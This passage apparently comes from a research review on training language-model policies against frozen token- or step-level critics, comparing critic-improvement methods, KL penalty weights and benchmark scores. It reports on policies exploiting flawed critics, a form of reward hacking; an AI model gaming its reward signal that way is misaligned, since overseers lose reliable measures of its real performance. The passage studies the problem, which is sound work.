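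Another approach is to reduce the critic's errors instead of strengthening the KL penalty. One training method compares correct and incorrect steps that follow the same text, and it lowered the share of wrong steps that the Qwen critic accepted from 69 to 47 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the improved critic scored 42.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 31.2 percent for one trained with the original, but it scored slightly lower on two of the harder benchmarks.

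There is little direct evidence on how the KL weight affects exploitation of a frozen token-level or step-level critic. DVPO compared two weights but didn't track true performance during training, and Gadetsky and colleagues used a single weight for every run. Neither set of results shows whether a stronger penalty would have delayed exploitation or only slowed all learning.
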